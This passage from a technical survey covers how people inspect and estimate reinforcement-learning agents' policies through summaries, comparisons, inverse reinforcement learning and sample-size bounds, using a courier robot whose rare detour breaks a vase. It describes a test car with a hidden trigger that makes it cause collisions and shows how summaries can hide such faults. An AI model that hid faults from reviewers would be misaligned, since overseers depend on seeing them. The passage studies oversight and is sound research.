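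Critical states can reveal three kinds of mistake: the agent may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a harmless state as critical, or fail to recognise a dangerous one. Huang and colleagues used the video game Pong to test how people respond to each. They showed most of their 72 participants a set of critical states with at most one mistake in it, and told the rest only that the policy wins 95% of the time. People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less than those who saw no mistake. A missing critical state did not significantly lower their trust. People react much more to what they see than to what is absent, so a manager whose summary leaves out the vase may trust the policy too much.

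A second study compared two simulated cars that crashed about equally often, one every 700 steps and the other every 640. The slightly worse car failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states, a minute of ordinary driving, or random states, then said whether they would take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse car than from the better one. But they were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either car, so seeing critical states increased their trust in the worse one too.

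Menkes and colleagues also wanted to help people decide when to take over from an agent. They chose clips by scoring how well a program that learned from them could predict the agent's actions elsewhere, an approach related to machine teaching. In their main study, a car drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. Each of the 160 participants saw a five-run summary with either a high or a low score. Those who saw the high-scoring summary were better at choosing when to take over (p = 0.02).

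### Showing where two policies differ

Separate summaries are not always a good way to compare two agents. Two competent agents may treat the same moments as important and act alike in them, even if they differ in many other places. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer cannot tell how each agent would have acted in the situations shown only for the other.

Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, compares two agents by running them together. One agent leads, meaning its actions determine the path, and at each state the program checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent act on its own choices for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the leader's path. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which states they encounter.

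The program ranks each disagreement by how far apart the two agents end up in value:

importance = | V(s₁) − V(s₂) |

Here s₁ and s₂ are the last states on the two paths, and V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates, on a common scale, of how good state s is. A disagreement about which side to overtake on gets a low score if both paths soon lead to equally good positions.

In a test with the game Frogger, 74 people had to identify the better of two players, drawn from three that scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points on average. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries were significantly better at this in all three comparisons than those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best player was indecisive, probably because a single clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

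The advantage was smaller in a second study, in which 45 people judged which of two cars had more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane, although its reward had nothing to do with lanes.

The method suits the two courier robots that differ only in what they do at a shut door. If the door shuts during the simulations, the robots will disagree only there, so the summary will show that disagreement even though neither robot's reward includes the vase. If the vase is close enough to the door, the clip will also show what happens to it. But Amitai and Amir used 10 simulations, and the courier robots would have only about a 5% chance of meeting a shut door in 10 runs.

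### Looking for unfamiliar situations

One can see what an agent does in a situation it seldom meets by putting it there. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) do this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They stop the agent at a random point in a run and let a second policy, the explorer, steer it somewhere new. The agent then takes over again while the viewer watches. The agent gets there by ordinary moves, so the new situation is always reachable.

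Frost and colleagues tested this with an agent that moves through four connected rooms. In one task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten clips, then chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do in the room where it failed. They were right 36% of the time with the explorer's clips, 15% with critical states and 4% with random clips, compared with 33% for guessing.

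The explorer's clips therefore barely helped, while the other two kinds, which never showed the agent in the room in question, did harm. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that people often assume an agent that does well in one place will do well everywhere. Each group had only ten people. In the other task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from various starting points. They were right 69% of the time with the explorer's clips and 63% to 64% with the others, but the difference was not significant.

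An explorer could take the courier robot to the detour on every run and quickly show that the robot breaks the vase there. The share of runs with a breakage would then depend on where the explorer takes the robot, not on how often the door is shut.

Observers can also ask for the situations they want to see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) searches a library of recorded runs. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system turns the request into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events, and shows up to four matching clips, chosen at random. An expert decides beforehand which features of a situation the menus include.

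Searching a library of runs combines choice with random sampling. If the library is a random sample of the robot courier's runs, the manager can search for every run with a shut door. The manager can then estimate how often the door is shut from the number of matches, and how often the vase breaks in those runs from a random selection of them. This doesn't require a menu entry for vases, but the manager has to suspect that the door matters. A search with no results could mean that the robot never meets the situation, or only that the library is too small.

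People could use the menus without any training in logic. Amitai and colleagues asked 40 people to match requests with videos or descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90% of the answers were correct on four of the six questions.

A smaller study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find faults. Thirteen graduate students examined a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, after which it tried to cause collisions. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five.

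The HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses. Four of its members had named the correct trigger after watching two example videos, but three of these later gave it up for a vaguer answer. They complained that they could not get the clips they needed to test their ideas. With so few people, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the complaint points to a drawback of a fixed summary, because a viewer with a theory about the cause of a fault needs to see cases that could disprove it.

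### Summaries in words

A written summary can cover many more runs than a person would watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turn an agent's observations and actions into sentences and give the log of 50 runs to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which describes the agent's habits. They generate ten descriptions for each agent and choose one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

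A text summary can include frequencies, which a handful of clips cannot. One summary gave an agent's usual run length as 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. But a summary can only cover what is in the log. For the courier robot, a log of 50 runs would have a 22% chance of including at least one with a shut door, and the summary could mention the vase only if the log recorded it.

Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The researchers gave full credit for each point that matched and half credit for a partial match. By this measure, the model's summaries covered 81% of what the students had written, and the students agreed with 82% of what the model had written. All the students rejected the model's claim that an agent frequently checks for walls. Someone who reads only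 the summaries can't tell which statements are wrong.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the model's text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding how an agent behaves overall. Some liked that the text explained the reasons for the agent's actions, but this is a doubtful advantage because the model could only guess those reasons from a record of what the agent saw and did.

Participants then had to match a summary to one of three agents, and the text gave them no significant advantage over the video. For one of the three agents, they were significantly more confident with the text but not significantly more accurate. A manager who finds a written report on the robot clear and convincing may therefore understand the robot no better than one who watched the clips.

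Summaries can also cover teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the paper's own summaries, and 3.1 with a separate graph of each agent's behaviour. Team summaries matter for checking side effects because clips of one agent at a time might not reveal those that no single agent causes.

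### Noticing a change for the worse

A policy may change after an observer has approved it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if an update has made an agent better or worse. The agent moved around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. It earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step.

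In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then switched to whichever policy, from a small set of ready-made ones, agreed best with the corrections so far. This could make the agent worse, and participants knew that. Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people, analysed the results of 280, and compared four ways of presenting the update:

- a message that the agent had changed, with no demonstration and no choice about accepting it
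- the old and new policies side by side on the board where the participant had made the corrections
- both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18
- both policies on the board where their scores differed most

When an update lowered the agent's average score over the 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the correct decision 72.7% of the time. People who saw the original board did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. They were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the original board itself, recognising 89.8% of improvements, compared with 77.7% among people who saw the board with the largest difference.

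As with the written summaries, people's preferences did not always match what helped them. They were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration, and those who saw the original board felt they had the best view of how their corrections had changed the agent. But people who saw the board with the largest difference ended up with better agents than those who saw a random board or only a message.

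Solomon and colleagues picked the board using the score that participants were supposed to care about, whereas HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values. This difference matters for side effects. The agents had learned from different rewards, and some had a much weaker aversion to lava than others. Because the score included a penalty for lava, the rule could pick a board on which the new policy ran into it. If the score had left lava out, running into it would not have made that board more likely to be picked.

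## Estimating a policy from observed trajectories

Suppose the building manager has 100 random recordings of the courier robot, and the door is open in all of them. The probability of this is (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. To learn what the robot would do at a shut door, the manager needs a method that estimates the policy from the recordings, including in situations they don't show. Different methods mostly give similar estimates for states that appear often in the recordings, but different ones for states that never appear, because each method makes a different assumption about the agent.

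### Counting actions

The simplest estimate is the share of visits to a state on which the agent took each action:

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a there. If the robot came to a junction 40 times and turned left 30 times, the estimated probability of turning left is 30/40, or 0.75. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) cites as a classic example a 1951 method in which the players of a game predict each other's moves from past frequencies.

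An observer who counts in this way assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the current state and that its policy does not change. If the agent has a memory, the observer can keep separate counts for each recent history. These histories need to be long enough to give reliable predictions but short enough that each has more than a few visits to count. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that search for the shortest history that still predicts well, and others that give recent actions more weight in case the agent changes.

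For a state the agent never visited, the formula gives 0/0. The observer can avoid this by starting every count at 1, which gives each of the robot's five actions a probability of 1/5 at the shut door. But these probabilities reflect only the observer's ignorance, since nothing in the recordings supports them.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning replaces the table of counts with a formula that covers every state. The formula, π_θ, contains adjustable numbers θ, and could be a decision tree or a neural network. The observer picks the θ that maximises

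Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

over all the recorded steps. This is maximum likelihood again, and if θ has a separate entry for every state and action, the result is the same as counting. With fewer entries, several states share the same numbers, so what the agent did in one state affects the prediction for others.

The observer therefore assumes that the agent acts the same way in states that count as similar under the formula. Some programs use an explicit measure of similarity. In simulated robot soccer, for example, a program can compare the positions of the ball and players with those in stored situations, and predict that the player will repeat what it did in the closest match.

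At the shut door, the prediction depends on how the observer describes the state. If the description includes only the robot's position, a shut door looks the same as an open one, and π̂ has the robot drive straight on. Suppose instead that it includes a variable x, which is 1 if the door is shut and 0 if it is open. A simple formula for the log-odds that the robot drives on is

b + w × x

Since x is 0 in every recording, the recordings affect b but give no information about w. The fitting program will still return some value for w. If w starts at 0 and fitting doesn't change it, π̂ again has the robot drive into the door.

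### Inverse reinforcement learning

An observer who assumes that the agent has a purpose can extrapolate further. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, behaviour cloning learns a policy directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward behind it. The observer then works out which actions would earn the most reward. A common choice is a weighted sum of features of the state:

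R(s) = wᵀφ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, such as whether the robot has delivered a parcel, and w is the list of their weights. Most algorithms alternate between finding the best policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to fit the recordings better.

This method requires stronger assumptions. The agent must be at least roughly optimal for some reward, and the features must include whatever the agent responds to. The observer must also know how the environment works, including the parts the recordings don't show. In return, the method predicts an action in every state.

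The manager sees that the courier robot always takes the shortest route and infers that it gains points for deliveries and loses some for each step. According to the building plan, the next-shortest route goes past the vase, so the manager predicts that if the door is shut, the robot will take this route and brush past the vase to save steps. Both predictions are correct, although no recording shows the robot near the vase.

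Suppose instead that the robot were the other courier from the introduction, which behaves the same except that it waits at a shut door. Its 100 recordings could be identical. In that case the manager would make the same predictions with the same confidence and be wrong.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If an agent is optimal, the action a that it takes in state s must earn at least as much as any alternative a′. The weights must therefore satisfy

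wᵀ(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) lists the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. Later steps usually count for less. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side, so it is known as a half-space constraint. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the result to Ng and Russell. The weights that satisfy all the constraints are those for which the policy is optimal.

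The courier's choice beside the vase gives one such constraint. Brushing past is worth 80 task points and breaks the vase half the time, while steering around it is worth 78 points and never breaks it. Let each task point have a weight of 1 and each broken vase a weight of v. The robot brushes past, so

(80 − 78) × 1 + (0.5 − 0) × v ≥ 0

and therefore v ≥ −4. A recording of this choice shows that the robot loses at most 4 points for a broken vase, but not whether it loses 3 points or none. The difference matters if the manager moves the vase so that steering around it costs only 1 point. A robot with no penalty would still brush past. A robot with a penalty of 3 would expect to lose 1.5 points by doing so, and would steer around.

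If the recordings never show the robot near the vase, they do not even limit the penalty to 4. The manager might then assume that the robot avoids breaking things, as a person would, and predict that it will steer around the vase.

More recordings of the same task can't settle which reward explains the behavior, because several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer has seen the whole policy and the environment stays the same. But rewards that fit one environment equally well can lead to different policies in another, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) stresses. The designer in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's procedure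 faces this problem when predicting what the robot will do in a rearranged room.

One response is to pick a single reward by a fixed rule. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent's choices are partly random and picks the reward that makes the recordings most likely. This gives a definite prediction but doesn't rule out the other rewards.

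Changing the environment is more informative. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for an observer who can design the tasks. In each state, a person can stay or move to a reference state with reward 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the total is above or below 0. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for all states at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow each to a range of about 0.002.

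Moving the vase has the same effect. If the courier still brushes past the vase when steering around it would lose only 1 point, its penalty is at most 2. If it steers around, its penalty is between 2 and 4. This works only if the robot replans for the new room and the manager can run tests as well as watch recordings.

### Weighing candidate policies

Instead of settling on one estimate, an observer can list several candidate policies and give each a probability. After seeing the agent take action a in state s, the observer updates the probability b(e) of each candidate e by Bayes' rule:

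b′(e) ∝ π_e(a | s) × b(e)

The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the manager considers two candidate policies, one that takes the detour when the door is shut and one that waits, and gives each a probability of 50%. Both act the same when the door is open, so the probabilities are still 50% after 100 recordings with the door open. The manager then predicts a detour with probability 50% when the door is shut, which reflects the evidence better than the confident prediction from inverse reinforcement learning. One recording with the door shut would show which of the two policies the courier follows.

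The observer assumes that the true policy, or something close to it, is on the list. If so, a few observations may be enough to find it. Albrecht and Stone warn that otherwise the predictions can be wrong, and the observer won't be able to tell from the probabilities. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction half the time, but one candidate turns left 90% of the time and the other 20%. After 10 left turns and 10 right turns, an observer who began with equal probabilities is 99.7% sure of the 20% candidate. The observer would have to compare that candidate with the raw counts to notice that it fits badly.

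In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) use Bayes' rule to model how a person learns about a robot. They suggest three sources for the person's candidate policies: a survey of users, demonstrations of what users expect the robot to do, and a set of possible rewards with the best policy for each. In their experiments, they used the third source and shuffled the feature weights to get 24 to 32 candidates for each robot.

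Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, do without a fixed list and spread the observer's belief over a continuous range of rewards. They assume that the observer expects the agent to favour better actions without always choosing the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The larger α is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. With α = 1 and the courier's five Q-values beside the vase (80, 78, 78, 77 and 77), the probability that it brushes past the vase is 73%. An observer who believed the courier lost 6 points for a broken vase would estimate that probability at 12%.

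Choudhury and colleagues use this gap to choose which behaviour to show. They score each step by dividing its probability under the true reward by its average probability under the rewards the observer believes in. Brushing past the vase would score about 6 for this observer, so it would be well worth showing. In simulation, their method gave better reward estimates than baseline methods, but they had not yet tested it on people.

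A list of candidates can also include systems that have no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of an object's path through a grid with four coloured balloons. A "device" looks up its next move in a table, based on its last move and what is in front of it, and there are about 10¹⁴ such tables. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Both explanations start with a probability of 50%.

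When the object went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was an agent rose to about 99.9%. The probability was still close to 100% for an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although one might say it wanted to avoid walls. Another object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation fitted this path much better if agents could have only one fixed goal, but the agent explanation fitted much better if they could change goals. Whether an observer judges that a system has a purpose can therefore depend on which purposes the observer has considered.

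### Machine teaching

In machine teaching, a sender who knows the policy looks for the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner can recover it. Brown and Niekum's program, SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), does this for learners who use inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the fewest runs that together imply every half-space constraint:

1. It computes the agent's best policy and the feature totals μ(s, a).
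2. It writes down the constraints for all states and actions.
3. It removes any constraint that follows from the others.
4. It simulates runs from each starting state and works out which constraints each run implies.
5. It picks the run that covers the most remaining constraints, and repeats this until none are left.

One example is a grid of six cells, one grey and five white. The agent loses points for every cell it enters, and more for the grey one. A run from one corner avoids the grey cell, which shows that grey is no better than white, but not whether it is worse. A run from the top right corner implies all the constraints, so it can teach the whole policy by itself.

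Always picking the run that covers the most constraints does not guarantee the smallest possible set. Brown and Niekum cite the standard bound for this procedure, which guarantees that the chosen runs cover at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many constraints as the best set of the same size.

On 20 random grids with 81 cells each, SCOT needed an average of 17 state–action pairs, and a learner who saw them chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. SCOT took about a second per grid. An earlier method, designed to shrink the volume of possible weights, took almost three hours per grid. It stopped after about 8 pairs, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

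SCOT would show the courier beside the vase only if the sender had included broken vases among the features. There would then be a constraint on v, and setting the limit of 4 points would require a run that brushes past the vase. Otherwise SCOT, like HIGHLIGHTS, could leave the vase out.

A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can infer more from them. Brown and Niekum wrote a program that favours rewards for which the examples would be both optimal behaviour and a good lesson. When SCOT chose the examples in a ball-sorting task, the program learned faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner. A manager who trusts the sender could reason that a helpful teacher would have shown any unusual behaviour near the vase. This reasoning would mislead a manager whose runs were sampled at random or chosen by a maker who wanted to make a sale.

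### How people fill in the gaps

Machine teaching works only if the sender knows how the observer learns. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) simulated some observers who inferred a reward and others who copied the agent's actions from similar states. The researchers tested each kind of observer on summaries designed for it and on summaries designed for the other kind. In a grid world, no summary worked well for both. In Pac-Man and a simulation of HIV treatment, some summaries worked better than others for the kind of observer they were not designed for.

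The same team ran new simulations of the three tasks and a study of people in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. In the grid world, an agent moved over tiles whose colours were worth between −100 and 100 points. In the HIV task, the agent decided at each step whether to give each of two drugs, based on six blood measurements. The Pac-Man game had one pellet and one ghost. With summaries designed for them, the copiers predicted more actions correctly in the HIV task and Pac-Man, while the reward-inferrers did better in the grid world. The grid agent headed for valuable tiles some distance away, but the copiers' description of a state included only the nearest tiles.

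The researchers recruited 147 participants online for the human study, which used only the HIV and grid tasks. They disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. Each participant saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table gives the share of correct predictions, along with the scores of the two simulated observers.

| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated copier | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
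|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Inferring a reward | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Inferring a reward | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid. In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary designed for copying. This fits their own accounts, since 78% said they looked for similar cases and only one person said they inferred what the treatment was for.

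In the grid, the type of summary made no significant difference. About 27% of participants described working out the agent's goal and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The groups were small (20 and 11 people), and because participants chose their own methods, the more able ones may have been more likely to think of a goal.

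People scored well below the simulated observers whose method matched the summary, perhaps partly because they paid attention to different features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours of the tiles. An observer's π̂ can therefore be much worse than the recordings allow, and a summary that lets a program reconstruct the policy perfectly may not help a person.

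People did better in Qian and Unhelkar's study, in which 24 participants learned about three simulated robots from 25 examples each and then predicted 75% of the robots' actions correctly. Many found a navigation robot with 400 states the hardest, and a recycling robot with about 80,000 states easy. The navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect. Familiar behaviour needs fewer examples because observers fill in the rest from their own expectations, which can be wrong for an unusual agent.

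### Comparing language-model agents on shared runs

For agents built on language models, researchers can often obtain the probability of each action. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, use these probabilities to compare agents without running them. They first collect a set of reference runs, which can come from any source. At each step, they give an agent the history so far and calculate the probability that it would take the recorded action. For agents i and j, the difference at step t is

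dₜ = log πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ) − log πⱼ(aₜ | hₜ)

The squared distance between the agents, D², is the average of (dₜ − d̄)² over all recorded steps, where d̄ is the average of dₜ. Subtracting d̄ removes differences in overall confidence, so the distance is 0 if one agent gives every recorded action half the probability that the other does.

Fujikawa and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two agents' trajectory distributions differ when the agents run on their own. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two agents assign to a run. They estimate it as D² times half the average length of a run, and their error bounds apply only to agents that are already very similar.

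The estimate was tested on less similar agents by running eight models on 988 household tasks in a text-based simulation and measuring the divergence for all 28 pairs. The rank correlation between the estimates and the measurements was 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same order. The estimated sizes of the divergences were much less accurate, with a median overestimate by a factor of 7.5. The method can therefore show which of several agents is most like one that an observer already knows, but not how much their behaviour differs.

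They also compared 100 models on 500 reference runs that two of the models produced. They could predict a model's success rate on new tasks in the same simulation from its position relative to the others, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 when predicting from its size. Models close together on the map also tended to take more similar sequences of actions than models that only had similar success rates.

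An observer who has only recordings can't use this method, because a recording shows which action the agent took but not how probable it was. Many companies that offer models online don't reveal these probabilities, so Fujikawa and colleagues tested only models with public weights. The comparison also misses any difference in situations that the reference runs don't include. If the door is open in every reference run, the courier that takes the detour and the one that waits give the same probability to every recorded action, so the distance between them is 0.

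## How accurate the estimate can be

More recordings improve the estimated policy π̂ in states the agent visits often, but they provide no information about a state until the agent reaches it. To know how far to trust π̂, an observer has to work out how fast it improves in recorded states and how often the agent will enter unrecorded ones.

### One state

Suppose the courier robot chose at random among its five actions at some junction, and the building manager estimated the probabilities by counting. If an action has probability q, the variance of its share of n visits is q(1 − q)/n, so the estimate is off by at most √(q(1 − q)/n) on average. The total variation distance is half the sum of these errors over all the actions. The sum is largest when all |A| actions are equally likely, which gives

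expected distance ≤ ½ √((|A| − 1)/n)

For five actions, the error bound is 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many visits. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this slow rate is unavoidable for random policies, even if there is only one state. A deterministic policy needs only one visit per state, but the manager has to know that the courier robot's policy is deterministic before relying on this.

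### From single states to whole runs

The errors in single states add up along a run. The distance between the trajectory distributions of π and π̂ is at most

Σₜ E[distance between π(· | sₜ) and π̂(· | sₜ)]

where the sum covers every step t, and E is the average over the states that the true policy visits at that step.

To see why, suppose π and π̂ run side by side from the same starting state, with the same chance events in the environment. Their random choices can be linked so that, in any state they share, they pick different actions with probability equal to the distance between their action distributions there. The two runs stay in the same state until they first pick different actions. The probability that this first happens at step t is therefore at most the average distance between their action distributions over the states that π visits at step t. Adding these up over all steps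 bounds the probability that the two runs ever differ, and the distance between the trajectory distributions is at most that probability.

Only the states that the true policy visits count, so mistakes in places the robot never goes don't make the estimate less accurate. For the two couriers that differ only at the shut door, the sum is 0.005, so the bound equals the distance between their trajectory distributions.

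If the average distance per step is ε and a run has H steps, the whole-run distance is at most Hε. For 50 steps and a distance of 0.001 per step, that is 0.05. The effect on the average penalty depends on how large the penalty for a run can be. If the only penalty is 1 point for breaking a single vase, the average is off by at most Hε. If the robot can do up to 1 point of damage at every step, the penalty for a run can reach H points, and the average may be off by as much as H²ε.

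Rajaraman and colleagues give a simple case in which the error does grow this fast. An imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake it earns nothing for the rest of the run. With ε = 0.001 and 1 point available per step, it loses on average about 4.9 points in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 points in a run of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss, because the imitator has twice as many chances to make a first mistake and loses about twice as many points when it makes one.

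### A state that never comes up

The sum above bounds the error, but the manager can't use it to work out how large the error is, because the manager doesn't know π. No method can estimate what the robot does in a state that isn't in the recordings, unless the method assumes something about the robot.

Two policies may differ in only one state, which a run reaches with probability p. Any run that avoids this state then has the same probability under both policies, by the product formula for trajectories. N independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The two policies therefore produce identical evidence with at least this probability, and any estimation method then returns the same π̂ for both.

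The courier robot finds the door shut in 1 run in 200. In 300 recordings, the manager can expect to see a shut door 1.5 times, but the probability of never seeing one is

(199/200)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the building gets the courier that takes the detour or the one that waits. In 22% of cases, the 300 recordings don't show which courier it is, and the manager's guess is then wrong half the time. The manager therefore names the wrong courier with a probability of at least 11%. A 95% chance of seeing the shut door at least once requires 598 recordings, and a 99% chance requires 919.

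A manager who picks the wrong robot will still correctly predict 199 out of 200 runs. But only the courier that takes the detour breaks the vase, so the manager can miss all the damage by making an error that is small for most purposes.

### Estimating how much is unseen

The recordings can provide a rough estimate of the probability that the robot's next run will contain a state not yet recorded. The estimate is the share of recordings that contain a state found in none of the others. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

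If 6 of the manager's 300 recordings contain a state that no other recording has, about 2% of future runs should take the robot to a state that is in none of the recordings. Because the robot is deterministic, a π̂ that copies its recorded actions would match it from start to finish in about 98% of runs. This assumes that future runs come from the same policy in the same building.

The estimate is right on average but can be wrong for any one set of recordings. Suppose the shut door is the only thing the manager might not have seen. There are three possibilities for 300 recordings:

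| Recordings with a shut door | Probability | Estimated chance of something new | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 | 0.5% |
| One | 34% | 0.33% | 0 |
| Two or more | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate and the true chance both average 0.11%. But the estimate is too low precisely when the manager has missed something, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the manager has seen everything.

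Rajaraman and colleagues call the total probability of all unseen items the "missing mass" and use a known inequality to limit how far it can exceed its average. For N independent draws from a set of |X| items, the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by 3√|X| ln(1/δ)/N or more is at most δ. With 100 states at a given step, 300 runs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.30, which is too wide to be of much use to the manager. With 30,000 runs, it would be 0.003.

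The estimate also depends on what counts as the same state. If the recordings give the robot's position to the millimetre, nearly every run contains a new state and the estimate is close to 100%. If the recordings leave out whether the door is shut, a run that ends at a shut door may look familiar. The estimate covers only how often the robot will be in a new situation, not what it will do there.

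### The cost of covering every case

Good–Turing uses the recordings the observer already has, while Rajaraman and colleagues ask how many recordings are enough for any agent with a given number of states. In their setting, the agent can earn up to 1 point at each of H steps and may follow a different rule at each step. The observer imitates the agent without seeing the points, and the error is how far the observer's average total falls below the agent's. Their bound on this error holds however the points are awarded, so it also applies to side effects if points are awarded for damage or for its absence.

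For a deterministic agent, behaviour cloning copies every recorded action and can go wrong only in a state that no recording reached at that step. If a state has probability p, N runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the missing mass. A common state is hardly ever missed, and a very rare one hardly matters. The worst case is a state with a probability of about 1/N, and even that adds less than 4/(9N). The missing mass at each step is therefore at most 4|S|/(9N) on average, where |S| is the number of states. Putting this in place of ε in H²ε gives

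expected shortfall ≤ 4|S|H²/(9N)

For the courier's 100 states and runs of 50 steps, it takes about 1.1 million runs to bring this below 0.1 points.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor in every environment. They construct an environment with many states that each have a probability of 1/(N + 1), so N runs miss any given state at a given step about 37% of the time. The agent's own action leads to a fresh random state, while any other action leads to a dead end. An imitator that reaches a state missing from the recordings has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it earns no more points in that run.

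For a random policy, the average shortfall is at most about |S|H² log(N)/N, nearly the same as for a deterministic one, even though the estimate for a single state improves slowly. If the robot turned left half the time, 100 visits might give an estimate of 0.55 and another 100 visits an estimate of 0.46. Averaging over many sets of recordings cancels these errors, so only the unseen states contribute to the average shortfall.

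A manager who has just one set of recordings can't rely on the faster rate. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) stresses that this rate applies on average and not with high probability, so the error for any single set may shrink only as 1/√N.

An observer who also knows how the environment responds to each action can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues' program for this case splits the recordings into two halves. It copies every action in the first half. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that simulated runs through those states go on to the same places as often as such runs in the second half do. For a deterministic agent, the shortfall is then at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N, so for runs of 50 steps the bound is about 7 times smaller, ignoring constants. No method can bring the shortfall below about |S|H/N in every case. Similarly, a good floor plan can help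 a manager estimate the robot's policy, but it doesn't help predict what the robot will do at a door it has never found shut.

### When longer runs don't need more recordings

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the factor H², which would make long runs very hard to learn from, is often avoidable. They also showed that under certain conditions the length of a run does not matter.

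A short argument shows why for deterministic policies. Let Π be the set of candidate policies, and suppose that one of them would depart from the robot's actions at some point in a fraction ρ of runs. The probability that this candidate fits all n recordings is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). The probability that any candidate so far off, or further, fits them all is at most |Π| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ρ gives

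ρ = ln(|Π|/δ)/n

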